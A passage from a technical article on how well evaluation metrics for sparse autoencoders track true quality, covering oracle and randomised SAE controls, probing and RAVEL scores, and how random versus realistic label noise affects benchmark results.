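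Some of the 92 probing tasks tested whether a single feature was firing, and others combined features, as in "feature 12 and feature 123, or else feature 1,037". The combinations imitate human concepts that a model may represent in several parts. As a further control, some tasks used only features outside the 4,096 most common ones, which an SAE with 4,096 latents shouldn't track.

The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and true quality. A good metric should have a correlation close to 1 in at least one column.

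| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, combined features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Probing, single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing scores track the quality of an SAE's directions better than the quality of its firing, which is odd because probing uses only the firing. Chanin's explanation is that a probe can set its own threshold, so latents that fire too often barely lower its score. The tasks also contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, which hides false positives that would sharply lower F1 for a rare feature. Probing barely separated the SAEs on single features, where nearly all scored above 0.99 although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

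A more serious fault is that SCR, at its standard setting of N = 10, ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though the oracle's directions and firings are perfect. This may be because a perfect SAE stores the unwanted attribute in one or two latents, so deleting ten also deletes useful ones. That would also explain why better SAEs get lower SCR scores when N is 500. Without the oracle, this problem would have been easy to miss, because the correlation of 0.65 looks respectable.

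SCR's correlation with MCC also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the catalogue's settings. Each correlation was calculated from only five trained SAEs, so the settings may matter less than this range implies.

#### Broken copies of a real SAE

Nobody can build an oracle for Gemma 2 2B, but broken SAEs are easy to make. Chanin made one by shuffling the directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents, without changing how the latents fire. He made another with random weights and the same average number of firing latents.

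| Metric | Trained SAE | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Description test | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to the probing metrics or the description test, because none of them uses the directions. These scores can still be used to study when a latent fires, but they can't support claims about what its direction means. Their baselines are also high. Random weights reach 0.744 on sparse probing, so training the SAE adds about 0.11.

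SCR and TPP scores did change after the shuffling, but Chanin advises against using either metric. A metric that detects a ruined SAE may still be unable to rank good ones. TPP's result is also doubtful, because the trained SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029.

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six metrics, but found that even it distinguishes poorly between variants of the same type of SAE. He used one synthetic catalogue for most of the correlations and one language model for the tests during training, so the results may differ with other catalogues or models.

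### Good scores from random parts

Korznikov and colleagues found that BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67% of the variance on their synthetic catalogue but recovered almost none of the features. They then used random controls to test how much a good score depends on learning.

A rough calculation helps explain this. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest match to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variance. If a program subtracted that part and repeated the search on the remainder, it would explain more than 90% of the variance after 20 rounds, even if none of the directions were a true feature. An SAE's encoder can't search as thoroughly, but 67% is much easier to reach.

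Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that their SAEs do something similar, mainly learning to choose useful combinations of nearly random directions. They think TopK SAEs did better because a strict limit on active latents per sample leaves less room for such alternatives.

Their partly random SAEs for Gemma 2 2B came in three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to fire.
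- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine the firing patterns, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives variance explained for JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160, and RAVEL scores for BatchTopK SAEs across a range of settings.

| SAE | Variance explained | RAVEL |
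|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | about 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAEs come closest to normal ones, but they are a weak control because they can still learn a lot. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

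The frozen encoder is the better control for labels that mark where a feature is present, because its firing patterns are random. When a classifier could use only one latent, the SAE with the frozen encoder reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. It has about 74,000 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary this large, some latents will match a concept by chance. The description test separated the two SAEs more clearly, as only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

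Korznikov and colleagues always let at least part of the SAE learn, whereas Chanin randomised all of it, so these results don't conflict with his random SAE's score of only 0.29 on RAVEL. Together, the two experiments suggest that an SAE can do well on RAVEL if it is partly trained but not if it is fully random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

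### Corrupting labels on purpose

None of these controls involves wrong labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help when a probe's training labels are unreliable. They reasoned that latents already resemble human concepts, so wrong labels might have less effect on a probe built on them.

The researchers used the 113 datasets that sae-probes later adopted, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. They trained an ordinary probe on the activation itself and an SAE probe on the 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative texts. They randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels and measured AUC on clean test labels. On average, the SAE probe had no meaningful advantage over the ordinary probe at any noise level.

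Random flips are a fairly gentle test of this idea. If half the texts are positive and a share η of the labels flips, the expected difference between the two averages becomes, for every latent,

observed difference = (1 − 2η) × true difference.

With 30% of labels flipped at random, every difference shrinks to 40% of its true size, but the order of the latents stays the same apart from sampling error, so the noise acts much like a shortage of data. An annotator who always marks "café" as French would instead make latents for borrowed words look like latents for French.

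Goodfire reports the opposite result for detecting personal data, where SAE probes beat other methods under label noise. It argues that earlier comparisons relied on well-defined tasks with good labels and may have underestimated SAEs. That objection doesn't apply to the label-noise test by Kantamneni and colleagues, who deliberately corrupted their labels. The type of noise or the task could explain why the results differ, but Goodfire's result is a company's claim about its own method.

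Random label flips reduce accuracy much more in some kinds of model than in others. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) used synthetic images of boards filled with handwritten digits, where a known rule decides whether a board is valid. With 30% of the training labels flipped, an ordinary neural network lost about 20 points of accuracy, while a model that first detects concepts and then learns how to combine them lost about five. Given the true rule for combining concepts, the second model lost no accuracy, because it did not have to learn the rule from the corrupted labels.

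#### Flipping labels on latents

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrupted labels attached to SAE latents. Their method looks for latents relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic requests, that never fire on the existing training data, and then generates texts to activate them. GPT-4o mini decides which latents are relevant, so these labels describe what a latent is useful for rather than where it fires.

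| Relevance labels flipped | Overlap with the original set of missing latents | Toxicity detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.6 |
| 10% | 82% | 61.6 |
| 20% | 67% | 59.7 |

The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, in per cent. The overlap is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. Replacing 20% of the latents in a set with the same number of new ones gives an overlap of 0.8/1.2, or 67%, and replacing 10% gives 0.9/1.1, or 82%. The flips therefore seem to have left the size of the set almost unchanged. This is a mild form of noise, because flipping 20% of the labels on all the irrelevant latents in a large dictionary would normally have added far more latents than it removed.

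A fifth of the selected latents changed, but the final score fell by only three points. This is good for the method, but it also means that a good final score is weak evidence that the labels were right. Li and colleagues also checked the labels directly. Two people agreed that 84% to 86% of the latents the model had called relevant were relevant. They looked only at latents the model had selected, so this check could not detect relevant latents it had missed.

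### How real annotators' mistakes differ from random flips

A benchmark for a different task, hallucination detection, offers a direct comparison of random and realistic errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a set of language model answers to questions about supplied documents. Each answer has a label for whether it contains a claim that the documents don't support. Between two and six people labelled each sentence, and the researchers kept their individual votes.

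They used these votes to corrupt the final labels in realistic ways. In one version, they picked an annotator at random and restored that person's labels wherever those labels differed from the final ones, which imitates a badly trained worker. In another, they restored dissenting labels at random from any annotator, which imitates poor quality control. They compared both with random flips, using 15% noise each time. They also tried labels from a language model, which were correct for 74.9% of the answers.

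The table gives F1 for four detectors. SelfCheckGPT checks whether several answers from a model agree, the two judges are prompted language models, and the fourth is a model fine-tuned on clean labels.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge | Judge with examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| One annotator's dissents | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
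| Scattered dissents | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| Language model's labels | 0.763 | not applicable | 0.929 | 0.708 |

Random flips lowered every score, roughly as the formula for independent errors predicts. For the judge without examples, the formula predicts about 0.62, and the measured score was 0.609. One annotator's dissents hardly changed F1 at the same noise level. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mostly about hard cases, where the detectors are often wrong too, so some label errors count against a detector and others in its favour. Scattered dissents lowered scores by 0.03 to 0.06, in most cases more than half as much as random flips did, although Chen and colleagues describe these results as similar to those for one annotator's dissents.

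Random flips also seem to have changed which thresholds were chosen. With 15% of labels flipped, SelfCheckGPT's accuracy fell from 0.757 to 0.578, but it should have fallen only to about 0.68 if its decisions had stayed the same. The researchers had chosen its threshold to maximise F1, so the threshold that scored best on the noisy labels was probably worse on the true ones.

The language model's labels raised scores. The score for the judge with examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929 because a very similar judge had produced the labels and made many of the same mistakes. The judge without examples has no score in that row, presumably because it would have been scored against its own labels.

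The type of error mattered much less in training. The fine-tuned model's F1 on clean test labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, whichever noisy labels it was trained on. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that realistic noise does significant harm compared with random noise, but report no significant difference in their results.

Even the clean labels here aren't exact. Individual annotators were about 77% accurate after training. The final labels come from majority votes, so mistakes that most annotators shared would remain in the labels the researchers treated as correct.

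### What exact synthetic labels can't tell

A synthetic catalogue can imitate annotators who struggle with hard cases. For the earlier feature with 1% prevalence, an annotator might add no false labels but miss 10% of the positives. These misses could be random, or they could fall on the positives that are hardest for the annotator, the probe and the SAE alike, including all those that the probe misses and most of those that the SAE misses.

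| Labels | Probe F1 | SAE F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 10% of positives missed at random | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| The hardest 10% of positives missed | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The missed-label rate is the same in the last two rows, but the missed labels lower the SAE's score in one and raise it in the other. An experimenter could produce the second pattern by deleting the labels of the weakest firings. They could also confuse related features, for example by marking "dog" whenever its sibling "bird" fires.

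Researchers can't use the catalogue to tell which of these patterns is realistic. Its features have no wording, so nothing in it corresponds to a borrowed French word, a sarcastic remark or an unclear instruction. α and β depend on the real texts, as does whether annotators and detectors make errors on the same ones. Researchers therefore have to measure α and β on a carefully labelled sample of the real benchmark and record which annotator errors coincide with the detector's. They can then use those rates and overlaps to corrupt the synthetic labels. For a rare feature, the sample has to include many negatives to estimate α precisely.
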